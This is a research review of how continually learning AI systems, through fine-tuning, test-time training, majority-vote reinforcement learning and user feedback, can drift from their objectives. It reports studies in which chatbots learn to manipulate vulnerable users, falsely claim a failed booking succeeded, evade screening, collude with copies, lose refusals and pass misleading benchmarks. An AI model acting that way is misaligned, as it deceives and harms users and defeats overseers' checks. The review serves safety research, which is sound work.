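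They had a language model write 1,000 question-and-answer pairs in which some behaviour was appropriate, and 1,000 test questions from a setting where the same behaviour would be wrong. In one set, the training examples concerned animal breeding, where selection by sex is routine, and the test questions concerned equality between men and women. They fine-tuned four small open models and had another model judge the answers. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. In a second set, they trained the models to recommend keeping and sharing research data, then asked about the private data of app users. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

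Broad alignment tests mostly missed the change. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave more than 2% misaligned answers. Mixing up to 4,000 general safety examples into the privacy set did not reliably help, but mixing in examples from the affected domain did. Questions from the two settings had similar representations before training, so training on one setting also shifted the other.

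Bakman and colleagues designed the test questions to resemble the training data, so these rates come from conditions that favour the effect. Rewording the questions lowered the rates, but they stayed above normal. The effect also appeared with Dolly, an existing set of ordinary instruction data.

A frozen agent can also overgeneralize a lesson, as Grok 4.3 did in SEABench with a written rule about family coordination. After fine-tuning, there is no written rule to read, and each training example looks harmless by itself. The natural comparison would be to put the same examples in a frozen model's prompt and ask the same test questions. Context has some influence, since a few good examples in the prompt substantially reduced the fault in the fine-tuned models.

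### Conclusions that persist

People sometimes reason their way to new values. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. In Ngo's main example, utilitarianism, someone who begins with ordinary intuitions about kindness, fairness and honesty may come to see them all as ways of increasing welfare. The process trades simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values and goals. Utilitarians put more weight on simplicity, so they accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant.

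Systematising values can have good or bad results. A model that values obedience and human morality might unify them into the goal of doing what people would want under ideal conditions. A model that has learned to appear trustworthy and to form emotional bonds might instead unify those into the goal of gaining influence over people. Ngo expects such shifts to be hard to predict and thinks unfamiliar situations could trigger them. A model might therefore pass its tests before release and systematise its values only afterwards.

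Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it could merge several values in the weights without any explicit reasoning. Alternatively, the model might reason through a conflict between its goals, and later training might write its conclusion into the weights. Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value narrows because training exercises only part of it. For example, a model that values resources in general, but trains only where money is available, may end up valuing money specifically.

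Subramani and colleagues expect capable agents to reflect on their goals, because goals such as helpfulness and honesty sometimes conflict and some tasks lead into areas where nobody's preferences are clear. Developers may also ask for reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its values and find that it endorses them. A learning agent may keep whatever it concludes. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about how reflection would affect values.

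An agent that keeps notes could show much of this drift even with frozen weights. It might write "when honesty and helpfulness conflict, put helpfulness first" in its notes file and follow that line in every later session. But training could not merge its values, because its weights do not change.

There is evidence that factual conclusions a model reaches in context can pass into its weights and broaden what it learns. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a model draw inferences from documents in its prompt, then added those inferences to its training data. The trained model did much better on questions that required reversing or combining the original facts. The argument that this also happens with values still rests on analogies with people, and neither Ngo nor Subramani and colleagues report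 an experiment.

### Spread between copies

Behaviour can also spread between agents through a shared record, without any change in weights. Han and colleagues tested this with eight agents built on the same model, with its weights frozen. In each of three rounds, the agents chose whether to collude, and all of them could see everyone's past choices and payoffs. Collusion increased an agent's capital by 20% if enough others joined in, and reduced it by 20% if too few did. When four colluders were enough, the original model colluded 76.8% of the time, and two versions trained against collusion did so 57.1% and 35.7% of the time. Collusion climbed again over the rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed.

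Text may be the more dangerous medium in one respect, because an agent whose learning is all stored in files can reproduce its personality by copying them, whereas an agent that learned in its weights would have to exfiltrate those weights. Subramani and colleagues nevertheless worry more about opaque shared memories. They also cite Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an agent a reason to shape its successors.

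Copies that share weight updates can also learn faster from small rewards. In the flattery model, one copy that made one update a day would take almost six years to reach 50%. If 100 copies each contributed one update a day to common weights, they would reach 50% in about three weeks. Averaging all 100 into a single daily update would remove the speed-up but reduce the noise.

### Can context imitate a weight update?

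One objection is that a frozen model already adapts in a way that amounts to changing its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a version of this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from the context, and a further layer with weight matrix *W* processes the result. Let *A*(*x*) be the attention layer's output for a word *x* without the context, and *A*(*C*, *x*) its output with context *C*. Removing the context and adding the following matrix to *W* leaves the final output unchanged:

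Δ*W* = *W*(*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)) *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

Multiplying *W* + Δ*W* by *A*(*x*) gives *W*·*A*(*C*, *x*), which is what the layer would have computed with the context in place. In a simplified model of linear regression, the implied change equals one step of gradient descent, the procedure that ordinary training uses. Using a different argument, Fan concludes that, under idealised assumptions, showing a model examples and fine-tuning it on them approximate the same predictor.

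However, Δ*W* depends on *x*, so each new word needs a different matrix, and the computer never calculates or stores any of them. A real weight update applies the same change to every input, which is why it can damage old behaviour or affect behaviour in other settings.

How well context can substitute for changing weights also depends on how much experience the agent has to absorb. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure how much fine-tuning and context each improve a model's predictions. They prove that if the data fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, fine-tuning can beat context only by the amount the model loses through poor use of what it has read. This supports the objection for short histories, but much less for months of feedback, which would not fit. They also measure predictive accuracy, which is not direct evidence about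 an agent's aims.

Even when the data fit in the prompt, a model can learn different things from reading them there than from being fine-tuned on them. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name always before the description, and then asked it to pick the name that matched a description. The model was almost always right when all the sentences were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after being fine-tuned on them. A test with frozen weights could therefore overstate how far a model will generalize from fine-tuning on the same data as easily as understate it.

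The objection refutes any claim that reward-driven change or spread between agents requires changing weights. It doesn't apply to the loss of safety training. A frozen agent's behavior is also still an unreliable guide to how broadly a narrow update will generalize.

### Freezing and testing any checkpoint

A learning agent has definite weights at every moment, so an evaluator can always save a copy, switch learning off and run the usual tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose doing this at regular intervals during each run in their sandboxes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has raised the concern that a system that learns from being evaluated may learn to pass evaluations. Testing a saved copy also addresses this concern, because the copy learns nothing from the test while learning is switched off.

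Frozen tests are therefore good for measuring drift, but only drift that learning has already produced. Tests on the release checkpoint can't detect drift caused by later learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that testing after every update is infeasible when a general-purpose system updates often and separately for each user.

A snapshot of a model's behavior is also a poor guide to how that behavior will change. Suppose one model flatters users 1% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. A test of 100 prompts would find no flattery from the first model in more than a third of runs, and none from the second in about nine-tenths, so an evaluator could easily find none in either. With the same users and learning rate, the first model would be flattering users 50% of the time after about 2,160 updates, and the second after more than 20,000.

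Pacchiardi and colleagues raise two further possibilities. Small differences in experience might grow until prediction becomes hopeless, as in weather forecasting, or a system might have several stable end states of which the sandbox runs reach only one. They recommend experiments to find out whether either obstacle arises.

### Do fine-tuning experiments already cover it?

A gradient step has the same effect in a laboratory as in a product. Researchers have spent years fine-tuning models and measuring the effect on their safety, and people who worry about learning agents rely on that work. For weight-based learning, Pacchiardi and colleagues take their examples of failure from one-off training. The experiments by Bakman and colleagues are of the same kind. The objection is therefore largely right for overwriting and narrow updates, because researchers can demonstrate both without a deployed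 agent.

A single round of training on a fixed dataset can still fail to show what happens when a model generates its own training data. If the developer in the flattery example saves the replies users approved of and trains the model to imitate them exactly, one round raises flattery from 1% to 1.08%, which no experiment of ordinary size would detect. Training repeatedly on that first batch would leave the rate at 1.08%. If the developer instead collects new replies from the updated model each time, every round multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.65/0.60, and the rate passes 50% after 58 rounds.

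Laboratory reinforcement learning already contains this loop, even without a live product or real customers, because the model's own replies determine its next update. The argument therefore only requires that experiments change the weights in response to the agent's own behaviour, run for enough rounds for small effects to build up, and handle the reference model as developers would in a real product.

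## Can test-time training change what a model aims at?

Test-time training changes a model's weights during use, sometimes every few words. Whether these changes can add up to a different objective depends heavily on whether the model keeps them after a session ends. In most current designs, they last only until the end of a document or problem.

### One update, step by step

Many designs divide the weights into two groups. The slow weights are the ordinary ones, which stay fixed after release, while the fast weights change as the model reads. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built this into a network as a "TTT layer", which does the following for each token (a word or part of a word):

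1. The slow weights convert the token into three lists of numbers, a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*.
2. The fast weights, here a matrix *W*, try to produce *v* from *k*. The loss is the squared error ‖*Wk* − *v*‖². It is self-supervised, which means that the target comes from the input itself and nobody has to label anything.
3. One gradient step changes *W* to reduce the error.
4. The layer applies the new *W* to *q*, and the rest of the network uses the result to predict the next token.

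With learning rate η, the third step is:

*W*(new) = *W*(old) − η · (gradient of ‖*W*(old)*k* − *v*‖²) = *W*(old) − 2η(*W*(old)*k* − *v*)*k*ᵀ

Suppose *W*(old) has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), with *k* = (1, 1), *v* = (3, 1) and η = 0.1. The old weights map *k* to (1, 1), which misses *v* by (−2, 0), a squared error of 4. The gradient has rows (−4, −4) and (0, 0). Subtracting a tenth of it gives new weights with rows (1.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), which map *k* to (1.8, 1) and reduce the squared error to 1.44. Storing this association also changes the layer's output for a different input, the query *q* = (1, 0), from (1, 0) to (1.4, 0).

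This loss trains the fast weights to recall what the text contains. It doesn't reward an outcome, such as a satisfied user, so any change in the model's aims would have to come from the content of the text or from damage to something the model learned earlier.

### Layers that learn within a context

A TTT layer can compute the same thing as linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that transformers use to read their context. Sun and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the fast weights start at zero, η is 1/2, and the layer computes every gradient at the starting point. Each token then adds *vk*ᵀ to *W*, and the output is the sum of all past values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. In this case, changing the weights and reading the context are the same calculation, and what the layer learns lasts no longer than an ordinary chat.

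Later designs have a more elaborate memory. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, so unexpected input changes the memory most. Their update also carries over part of the previous step:

*S*(new) = η*S*(old) − θ · gradient, and *M*(new) = *M*(old) + *S*(new)

Here *M* is the memory's weights, *S* is the accumulated surprise, η sets how slowly old surprise fades, and θ sets how much new surprise counts. The old surprise helps the memory record what follows a surprising event, when the gradient may already be small. A decay term gradually erases old content. Titans can handle contexts of more than two million tokens.

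*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents Hope, a prototype built on these ideas, with memory components that update at different rates. The fast ones adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones hold more persistent knowledge. Hope's designers want to do away with separate training and test phases.

Researchers have also simplified the learning task and made test-time training easier to add to existing models. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds fast weights to existing open models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

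### Adapting to one problem

Another family of methods trains a model on a single hard problem and keeps only the solution. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to one problem at a time, such as making code run faster, with a reward from a program that scores each attempt. The trained model doesn't need to be good at anything else. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small guidance model, which learns to propose high-level changes, and leaves the much larger model that writes the solutions unchanged.

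A model might hack its reward here by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. The resulting solution would remain, but the model would lose any tendency it had learned to look for such faults, as long as the next problem starts from the original weights.

### The reset rule

In Sun and colleagues' layers, every sequence begins from the same weights, which the developers train before release. The fast weights in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) also return to their learned starting values between sequences. Each conversation therefore starts from the same weights, so a user could influence the model during a conversation, but that influence would not carry over to the next user.

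Without the reset, each session starts from the weights that the last one left. The numerical example shows the difference. Suppose every session contains the same pair of *k* and *v*, and look at the first number that the layer outputs for *q*, which was 1 at release:

| Session | With a reset between sessions | With fast weights carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
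| 3 | 1.40 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.99 |

The carried-over weights stop changing near 2, because by then they have learned the pair and the error is nearly zero. Removing the reset therefore lets drift accumulate, but not endlessly. The weights move towards whatever values fit the stream of text, so a different stream would move them elsewhere.

*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) reports something similar in a real model. The model read six kinds of text in turn, including mathematics, law and patents, with 4 million tokens of each, and updated only its fast weights. Its predictions improved on each kind of text after it had read it, but later text often erased the gains. Nobody has tested whether later text erases learned tendencies in the same way. If it does, a few odd sessions would leave little trace, and lasting drift would require recurring pressure.

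Work on image classifiers gives mixed evidence about long runs. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse over 256 batches of distorted images without a reset. The accuracy of one method that carried its changes forward rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the same distortion returned. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) report that over longer periods errors can build up until the classifier assigns every image to a few classes. A full reset removes what the model has usefully learned along with the errors, so they reset only some parts of the model, and only when collapse seems likely. A developer who wanted an assistant to remember its users would have the same reason to weaken a rule requiring full resets.

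### Refusals within a single answer

Resetting a model's weights after it answers does not protect the answer it has just given. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) gave open models 50 harmful requests. Before answering, each model took between one and ten gradient steps on the text of the request, with no harmful examples added, and its weights were reset afterwards. The researchers drew ten replies to each request and counted a failure if a judge model found at least one of them harmful. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the average failure rate rose from 4% to 17%.

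The increase varied by model. When all weights were trained, Llama3 8B's failure rate rose from 2% to 24% after two steps. Gemma 7B's rose from 10% to 18% after one step but fell to 6% after two. With 50 requests, Gemma's rise is only four extra failures, which could easily be chance. The two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, barely changed, though the training settings were not tuned for them. When an attacker could choose the training material, larger models were no safer, and average failure rates reached 95%.

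Antonelli and colleagues also found that training on one prompt can produce broken text that a judge mistakes for a harmful answer, inflating the failure rate by up to 13 percentage points. They corrected for this by counting broken replies as safe. The results are decent evidence that a few updates can weaken refusals in small models, but they provide little evidence about objectives, since the change lasts only until the answer ends.

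### Learning from a majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) changes a model for longer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer each unlabelled question 64 times and takes the most common answer as correct. Replies that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded replies more likely. The model goes through the same set of test questions 10 to 80 times, with no reset between questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its accuracy on other mathematics tests rose too, so the changes were not confined to the training questions. Zuo and colleagues leave learning from a live stream of new questions to future work.

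The method can work even when the majority is usually wrong. On that competition, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Wrong answers to mathematics problems tend to differ from one another, so most don't match the wrong majority answer and correctly receive a reward of 0. This protection disappears when there are only two options, such as refusing or complying, because every reward is then wrong whenever the majority is wrong.

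The flattery model from the previous section can also be applied to a two-way vote, but the gap in reward rises from 0.05 to 1 if the vote always goes to the more common behaviour. With that gap, a model that refuses a certain request 60% of the time would refuse it 90% of the time after about 12 updates, and one that refuses 40% of the time would fall to 10% equally fast. Because majority voting exaggerates existing leanings, a habit that appears in 1% of replies would become even rarer, whereas user approval can make such a habit more common.

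*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to stop a popular wrong answer to a math problem from gaining votes each round. No tool can verify a choice between two values in the same way.

Training on one question also affects the answers to others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. A tendency that pushes all answers in the same direction, such as a preference for one number, is rewarded on every question at once. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), this can end with the model giving the same answer to everything. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), rewards that a model generates for itself eventually led to collapse regardless of the training settings, although majority voting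 was among the slowest to degrade.

A bonus for rare answers may help, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows that its effect depends on when it is added to the rewards. The usual algorithm divides the rewards for each group of replies by their spread. A fixed bonus prevented collapse when it was added before this division, but not after.

### Refusals under majority voting

The most detailed safety measurements come from Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They ran TTRL on five small models, mostly for 250 steps, with no KL penalty. One stream contained only competition mathematics. In a second, they added jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals, at a rate of 60 for every 100 mathematics problems. In a third, they added 50 ordinary instructions instead. They then measured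 how often each model gave harmful replies to jailbreak prompts that it had not trained on:

| Model | Before | After mathematics only | After mathematics and jailbreak prompts | After mathematics and ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

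Training on mathematics alone made little difference. Training on jailbreak prompts usually made the models safer, and across three collections the share of harmful responses fell in 13 of 15 cases. It rose only for Qwen 1.5B, from 82% to 94%, on prompts tuned to defeat a Llama model. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour is already dominant. *Safety Instincts* (2025) relies on a related effect. Well-aligned models tend to be more confident when they refuse, so rewarding confidence strengthens refusals without safety labels.

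Qwen 0.5B doesn't fit that conclusion. On the same Llama-tuned prompts, it went from 74% harmful replies to none. The voting method may explain this. The program takes the last token of each reply as its "answer", and refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful replies end in many different ones. If 17 of 64 replies are refusals with the same ending, they can win the vote against 47 harmful replies that all end differently. Khattar and colleagues use this to explain why refusals grew more than harmful behaviour did. A detail of the scoring code may therefore have determined whether refusals or harmful replies increased.

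The models may seem safer partly because they have lost ability. After training with one set of jailbreak prompts, Llama 1B solved 1.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with 6.2% before any training and 10.8% after training on mathematics alone. It often replied that this was a classic problem and the answer was 0, and a model that gives stock replies like this to everything will produce few harmful ones. In a test on Qwen 0.5B, the researchers gave no reward whenever the majority answer was not a number. Both the extra refusals and the loss of accuracy disappeared, which is good evidence that votes on the jailbreak prompts had caused them. This filter failed against prompts designed to exploit the reward, and such prompts raised the share of harmful replies from Llama 8B to 45%.

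The ordinary instructions matter most for objective drift because they contained no attack and still made all five models more harmful, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to comply in general. If so, a stream of harmless instructions changed a broad tendency that also affected how the models responded to a different kind of request. The models were very small by current standards.

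### An experiment that would measure objectives

Neither of these safety studies measures an objective, because a refusal rate describes only one propensity. Papers on fast weights sometimes report "drift", but this is not objective drift. In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026), for example, drift is the distance between the memory matrix produced by the model's own text and the one produced by the correct text.

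The smallest experiment that could detect objective drift would change one ingredient of Khattar and colleagues' design. In place of jailbreak prompts, the stream would contain choices between two legitimate goods, such as whether a coding assistant should report a minor fault or meet a deadline. Each reply would end with the letter A or B, and the experimenters would randomise which option had which letter. A model that had collapsed into always answering A would then score 50% and not appear to have a preference. The steps would be:

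1. Choose an open model of about 8 billion parameters and 200 software scenarios in which it favours reporting the fault about 60% of the time.
2. Make three copies. One runs TTRL on mathematics and the software scenarios, one runs it on mathematics alone, and one stays frozen.
3. Switch learning off, clear the prompt, and give every copy 400 new choices between candour and punctuality in unfamiliar settings, such as a hospital or a building site.
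4. Check that each copy still understands the options and can still do the mathematics.

Four hundred choices per copy would give a good chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 70%. The vote should push the software choices towards 100%, which would show only that the model had acquired a habit. A similar shift in the hospital and building-site choices, without a loss of skill, would be evidence of objective drift. A model that initially leans towards punctuality should then shift in the opposite direction.

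A version with fast weights would test the reset rule. Two copies would read the same long series of documents in which people put candour first, but only the first copy's fast weights would be reset after each document. Before the test, the experimenters would clear the text from both copies and leave the second copy's fast weights in place. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) also lets only the weights carry experience into the test. Because its test involves further training, it also resets the optimiser, the part of the training program that stores information about recent updates. Clearing the text would be enough in the fast-weights experiment if learning were switched off during the test.

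## Does learning from user feedback teach a model to manipulate its users?

In majority voting, a model's rewards depend only on its own answers. When users supply the rewards, its answers can also affect the people who will judge its later answers. A coding assistant that learns from approval could raise its approval rate by writing better code. The rate would also rise if users stopped checking the code, if critical users left, or if the assistant worked out which users approve of bad work. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the reward, whether it improves the code or has one of these other effects.

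Suppose an assistant flatters everyone. Ten percent of its users like this and stay, while 10% of the others leave each month. After a year, people who like flattery make up 28% of the users, although nobody's tastes have changed. If the assistant is still learning, flattery now gets better feedback on average than it did at release, because the assistant's past flattery drove other users away.

### Learners that change their own inputs

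Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A distributional shift is a change in the data that a system receives, and it is auto-induced when the system's own outputs cause it. Outputs can change who uses the system, as in the flattery example, or what each user wants, as when one false news story makes people more interested in similar ones. Some of these shifts are welcome. A collision warning, for example, is meant to change how drivers behave.

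A learner may benefit from a shift in its users' behavior without learning to cause it. For example, if training counts only the current click, it doesn't reward a recommender for changing what users will click next week. Krueger and colleagues call this kind of incentive hidden. They built two very simple tests of whether changing the learning algorithm, but not the reward, would reveal it.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if the learner doesn't influence them. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero at the next step. Suppose both normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one number at every step raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but removes the error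 on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25.

In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, so an agent trained only on its current reward should defect every time. It would then earn −0.5 a round, while constant cooperation would earn 0. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure here because it means the agent has begun to exploit its influence on its own future situation.

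Learners given ordinary training almost never failed either test. Many failed when population-based training was added, especially in large populations. This method runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied more often. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each move, also failed without a population, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received the rewards for repeated defection and repeated cooperation, which led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

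These results matter for products because companies also select among learners. A company that trains several versions of an assistant and keeps the one that retains the most users runs a similar loop, even if each version learns only from immediate approval.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that sacrifices reward now to improve its environment leaves the benefit to a competitor. Swapping brought failures close to the ordinary level in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. It did not work in a simulated news service, where articles changed readers' interests and loyalty. Population-based training made that service's predictions more accurate and its readers change faster, but only among recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy. The simulated readers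 were designed to drift, so the experiment provides little evidence about how fast real readers would. Swapping would also be awkward for a personal assistant, which is supposed to stay with one user.

### Training a chatbot for approval

Four years later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for harmful ways of winning approval in a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, and repeated the following cycle:

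1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, whose situations Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in advance.
2. Another language model plays each user and rates the chatbot's replies.
3. The highest-rated conversations count as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated as a thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) makes the approved replies more likely and the others less likely. It needs only single ratings, whereas many methods need users to compare two replies.
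5. The updated chatbot starts the next cycle.

The experiments covered four kinds of use:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. | To encourage it |
| Booking | A tool for buying tickets fails, and the user can't see the error. | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. | To leave out the drawbacks |
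| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion. | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Outside the advice setting, the original chatbot almost always behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and grew more extreme. KTO doesn't search for new strategies, so the training must have built on small chance differences between replies the chatbot already produced. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

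"Manipulation" in the title covers several behaviors. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot learns to exploit weaknesses that the user already has. It gives only one reply, so it cannot change the user and then benefit from the change. The advice setting comes closer to auto-induced shift, because the reply influences what the user does next, and a user who enjoyed the harmful activity may rate later replies more highly. Even there, each cycle draws on the same kinds of users as the last. Training over conversations of up to ten steps did not show more harm than training over one or two, because it was too unstable.

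### Targeting a small minority

Realistically, not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into exploitable ones (which they call "gameable") and others who rewarded sound advice. The background notes contained hints that exploitable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made up their own minds. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on notes describing users as gullible.

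To see why training favours this, suppose exploitable users approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 50% of candid ones, while other users approve of 20% of encouraging replies and 80% of candid ones.

| Policy | Exploitable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 50% | 80% | 79.4% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Encouraging only with exploitable users | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

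Targeting raises average approval by less than one percentage point, which a developer tracking that average could easily miss. But if the model can tell the groups apart, it can learn a separate habit for each, so the candid majority does not protect the minority. The size of the minority mainly affects how quickly the model learns to exploit it. With these rates and the equation from the flattery model, a chatbot that starts by encouraging 1% of exploitable users would reach 50% after about 270 updates if every user were exploitable, and after about 13,500 if 2% were.

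### Safeguards and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They mixed existing safety data into every cycle, but this helped little even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tested several versions of this screening, including ones that used a general prompt, a written set of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and one that reused the rejected conversations as negative examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

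In the booking setting, screening stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success. It then learned to steer users away from booking, which the screening model was worse at recognising. In the therapy and politics settings, screening removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed. Screening seems to leave the incentive in place, so training still rewards whatever the screening misses.

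Public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every user was exploitable. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on these tests would have been falsely reassured.

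Such tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour, and even a sample of real conversations could miss it. If 2% of users are exploitable, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them and would usually include only one or two. Evaluators would do better to sample unusual users deliberately, but this requires access to the agent's real conversations.

### Does the result hold for other models?

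*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were exploitable. A separate judge model scored how strongly each reply encouraged harm or echoed the user's politics. The measure of exploitation was the difference in scores between exploitable users and the others.

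Larger models exploited users less in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) and more in the advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72) settings. In the therapy setting, larger models could earn high ratings safely, for example through a better tone. Further experiments linked the difference between settings to the chatbot's stated role and to how openly the prompt revealed that a user was exploitable. The therapy prompt states the relevant traits, but in the other settings the model must infer them from the user's phrasing, which larger models may do better. These results give little guidance about models far larger than 14 billion parameters.

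The training method also matters. Eshuijs and colleagues report that the original experiments sampled 160 conversations in each cycle and trained on the ten best and ten worst. If 2% of those users were exploitable, about three conversations would involve them, and these would supply three of the ten positive examples if they earned the top ratings. Eshuijs and colleagues' own experiments used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt. Each run included about 300 prompts from exploitable users, with five replies to each. A model that encouraged harm in 1% of its replies would produce a harmful reply to only about 15 of those prompts, and at 0.1% to only one or two. Good initial behaviour therefore gives some protection, as in the flattery model. Eshuijs and colleagues found that this protection disappeared when training used replies the model had not generated itself.

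Most of the safety benchmarks they checked could not predict, before training, which models would become harmful. In the advice setting, models with safer sycophancy scores did exploit users less (a correlation of −0.87). With 11 models and many comparisons, though, a few strong correlations could arise by chance.

### Harm that users did not reward

A model can become more harmful even when its users approve of good behaviour. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on its replies to 20 harmful requests, none of which it initially fulfilled. Simulated users commented on the replies, accepting and praising refusals, and training moved the model towards what it would have said if it had already seen the comment.

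On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, the model's compliance rate rose from 31% to as much as 64%. It reached 55% when training used only replies the model had written without seeing a comment. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest combined harm score on two benchmarks, so these figures describe a bad point in each run. Nobody had rewarded compliance, so this rise isn't manipulation, and a rise in harmful behaviour after learning from users is poor evidence that users wanted it.

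A closely related method gave better results on real conversations. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained four small models on 14,000 logged conversations, using each user's next message as the comment. Qwen3-8B improved on all five of their measures, including instruction following, writing and general knowledge. The only notable loss in any model was Qwen3-4B's 1.2-point drop on hard maths and coding prompts. This is good evidence that models can learn useful things from ordinary user messages. However, the logged replies came from older GPT models, so the trained models never influenced the users they learned from. General benchmarks would probably also miss harm aimed at a few people.

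### Learning from everyday conversations

An agent can learn from users who never rate its replies. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates the model weights behind OpenClaw, a personal agent, while people use it. A judge model reads what happens after each reply and votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the user's next message contains a correction, the judge also condenses the correction into a hint. Training then moves the agent towards what it would have said with the hint in its prompt.

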